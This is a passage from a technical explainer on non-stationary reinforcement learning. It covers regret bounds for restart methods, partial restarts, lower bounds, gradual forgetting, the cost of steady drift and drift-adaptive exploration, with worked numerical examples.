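| Widened sets (Cheung and colleagues) | Continuing | $B$ | $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}+\sqrt T$ |
| Widened sets, self-tuning | Continuing | Nothing | $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}+T^{3/4}$ |
| RestartQ-UCB (Mao and colleagues) | Episodic | $B$ | $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T$ |
| MASTER | Episodic | Nothing | $\min\{\sqrt{NT},\,B^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\}$ |
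| MASTER | Continuing | $D_{\max}$ | $\min\{\sqrt{NT},\,B^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\}$ |

The constants matter in practice. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) prove that MASTER's tests cannot trigger a restart in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps, which is 39 years at one decision per second. With Wei and Luo's proposed settings for a two-armed bandit, the threshold is at least 143 billion steps. In runs of up to $4\times10^{14}$ steps, the regret bound exceeds the total reward available. In simulated bandits with occasional jumps, methods based on standard change detection consistently beat MASTER.

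Restarting on a fixed schedule also wastes data. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, modify RestartQ-UCB, which resets every action value to the largest possible return. For the first move of a ten-step episode with rewards up to 1, that means a value of 10. Their partial restart instead raises the learned value by the most that the budgets allow the optimal one to have changed:

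$$\Delta Q\le B_r+\tfrac12B_p\,Q_{\max},$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest optimal value at later steps. With $B_r=0.1$, $B_p=0.4$ and $Q_{\max}=1$, a learned value of 0.5 goes up to 0.8. They also let the agent decide when to restart, by comparing its recent reward with the best it has earned so far. The new restarts reduced dynamic regret by 74% on random MDPs and by 91% on a task designed to be hard to explore. However, a restart rule based on falling reward can't detect that an option the agent has stopped using has become better.

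### The best rates known in 2025 and 2026

According to Wei and Luo, the rates $\sqrt{NT}$ and $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ are the best possible in terms of $N$, $B$ and $T$, even for a learner that knows $N$ and $B$. Recent lower bounds have the same form. *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (2026) extends them to a seller who sets prices as demand changes, and shows how the unavoidable regret depends on the number of customer features as well as the amount of change.

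Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, studies how much easier the problem becomes when rewards have little noise, and determines the best possible regret for every combination of noise and variation budgets, up to one logarithmic factor. Low noise makes estimation easier, but the agent still has to check unused options in case they have improved. With noise-free rewards, a policy that doesn't know the budget cannot match every policy tuned to a known budget, and its unavoidable loss is of order $(T/A)^{1/4}$.

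Learners can also forget gradually, by giving each observation less weight as it ages. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) analyses this approach for MDPs described by unknown parameters. If each step multiplies the weight of old data by $w$, the two main terms in the regret are of order $B(1-w)^{-3/2}$ and $T\sqrt{1-w}$. Setting $1-w=\sqrt{B/T}$ makes both of order $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. Gradual forgetting is simple to run, but its proven rate is the slower one.

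### The price of steady drift

If the environment drifts by $L$ at every step, it uses a budget of about $LT$ over the run. Putting this into the better of the two rates gives

$$(LT)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}=L^{1/3}\,T .$$

Regret now grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per step stays at about $L^{1/3}$ however long the agent learns. With $L=0.001$, this loss is 0.1, ignoring constants. Gerogiannis and colleagues likewise note that regret can grow more slowly than $T$ only if the changes diminish fast enough.

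More experience does not help, because old data go out of date, as they did when the robot estimated a slip probability. For $L=0.001$, detecting a difference of 0.1 between the average rewards of two levers takes about 100 pulls, and 100 steps of drift can erase that difference.

The full bound for continuing MDPs is much weaker. Wei and Luo's leading term is $D_{\max}S^{2/3}A^{1/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, so under steady drift the loss per step can be up to $D_{\max}S^{2/3}A^{1/3}L^{1/3}$. With ten states, four actions and a diameter of ten, this is about $74L^{1/3}$. At $L=0.001$ the bound allows a loss of 7.4 per step, although the reward per step is at most 1. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 per step would require $L$ to be below about $2.5\times10^{-9}$.

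### Adjusting exploration to measured drift

Instead of restarting, an agent can explore more when its environment changes faster. In *Tracking Drift*, first posted in January 2026, Wang and colleagues do this for learning methods that give the agent a bonus for acting randomly. The weight of the bonus, $\lambda$, controls how random its actions are. If the best policy moves by $\xi$ in one step, the loss at that step is at most about

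$$\frac{C_1\,\xi}{\lambda}+C_2\,\lambda ,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The first term is the cost of adapting too slowly and the second is the cost of unnecessary randomness. The best weight is $\lambda=\sqrt{C_1\xi/C_2}$, so if the drift is four times as fast, the bonus should be twice as large.

This rule has regret of order $\sqrt{BT}$, which is smaller than $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when $B$ is less than $T$. This is consistent with the lower bound because the result treats the optimal action values as available at each step and puts the errors from learning them in a separate term. Under steady drift, even this planning part of the regret is of order $\sqrt L$ per step and does not vanish.

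The agent can't observe $\xi$, so in practice Wang and colleagues estimate drift from the 90th percentile of the size of the agent's prediction errors in each batch of data. These errors tend to rise when the environment changes, but they can also be large because the agent is still learning. The proof also requires a learning rate that is proportional to $\lambda$ and never decreases, so it does not cover schedules that reduce exploration in calm periods, which the method is meant to do.

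They added the method to four standard algorithms and tested it on 12 tasks, most of them with simulated robots. The table shows how long the agents took to regain their earlier performance after sudden changes, as a share of training time, averaged over all tasks. It also shows the share of performance lost to steady drift on the five MuJoCo robots.

| Algorithm | Recovery time: original | Recovery time: adjusted | Loss to steady drift: original | Loss to steady drift: adjusted |
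|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 14.0% | 7.7% | 24% | 24% |
| PPO | 12.1% | 8.4% | 27% | 16% |
| SQL | 15.7% | 9.7% | 34% | 2% |
| MEow | 11.6% | 6.4% | 23% | 10% |

Recovery became faster for every algorithm, but the results for steady drift were less uniform. Under drift, adjusted SAC scored 0.94 and the original 0.76, but the score without drift rose in the same proportion, from 1.00 to 1.24. For SAC on these robots, the method improved learning in general, but drift still reduced performance by the same share.

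### A total loss or a single run

A regret bound limits the total loss, but not when the losses occur. If a learner's regret is 500 over 10,000 steps, it may have lost 0.05 at every step, or it may have earned nothing for 500 steps in a row while the ideal agent earned 1 at each. An advertiser who places thousands of bids a day can accept either pattern, but a regret bound isn't enough for a robot that crosses an icy bridge only once, because it doesn't rule out a large loss during that crossing.

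Cheung and colleagues also require that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. The bridge problem violates this assumption because a fall ends the run, which makes the diameter infinite. If someone carried the robot back to the island after each fall, the theory would apply, and the falls would count towards its regret.

Even then, the guarantee is informative only after many steps. With ten states, four actions, a diameter of ten and a total budget of 1, Wei and Luo's regret bound for continuing MDPs drops below the largest possible reward only after about 840,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. A worst-case value applies from the first step of a single run, but the planner needs a model and a valid limit on change before the run starts.

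A worst-case planner can also use a budget, but the adversary may then use up all of it at the next step. A budget that lets the chance of a fall rise by 0.2 in total therefore protects the robot no better than a fixed set of that width. Under this budget, the robot's worst-case chance of surviving ten moves is 0.11, compared with 0.31 under a drift bound of 0.02 per step. Over twenty moves, the budget gives the better guarantee, 0.012 compared with 0.007.
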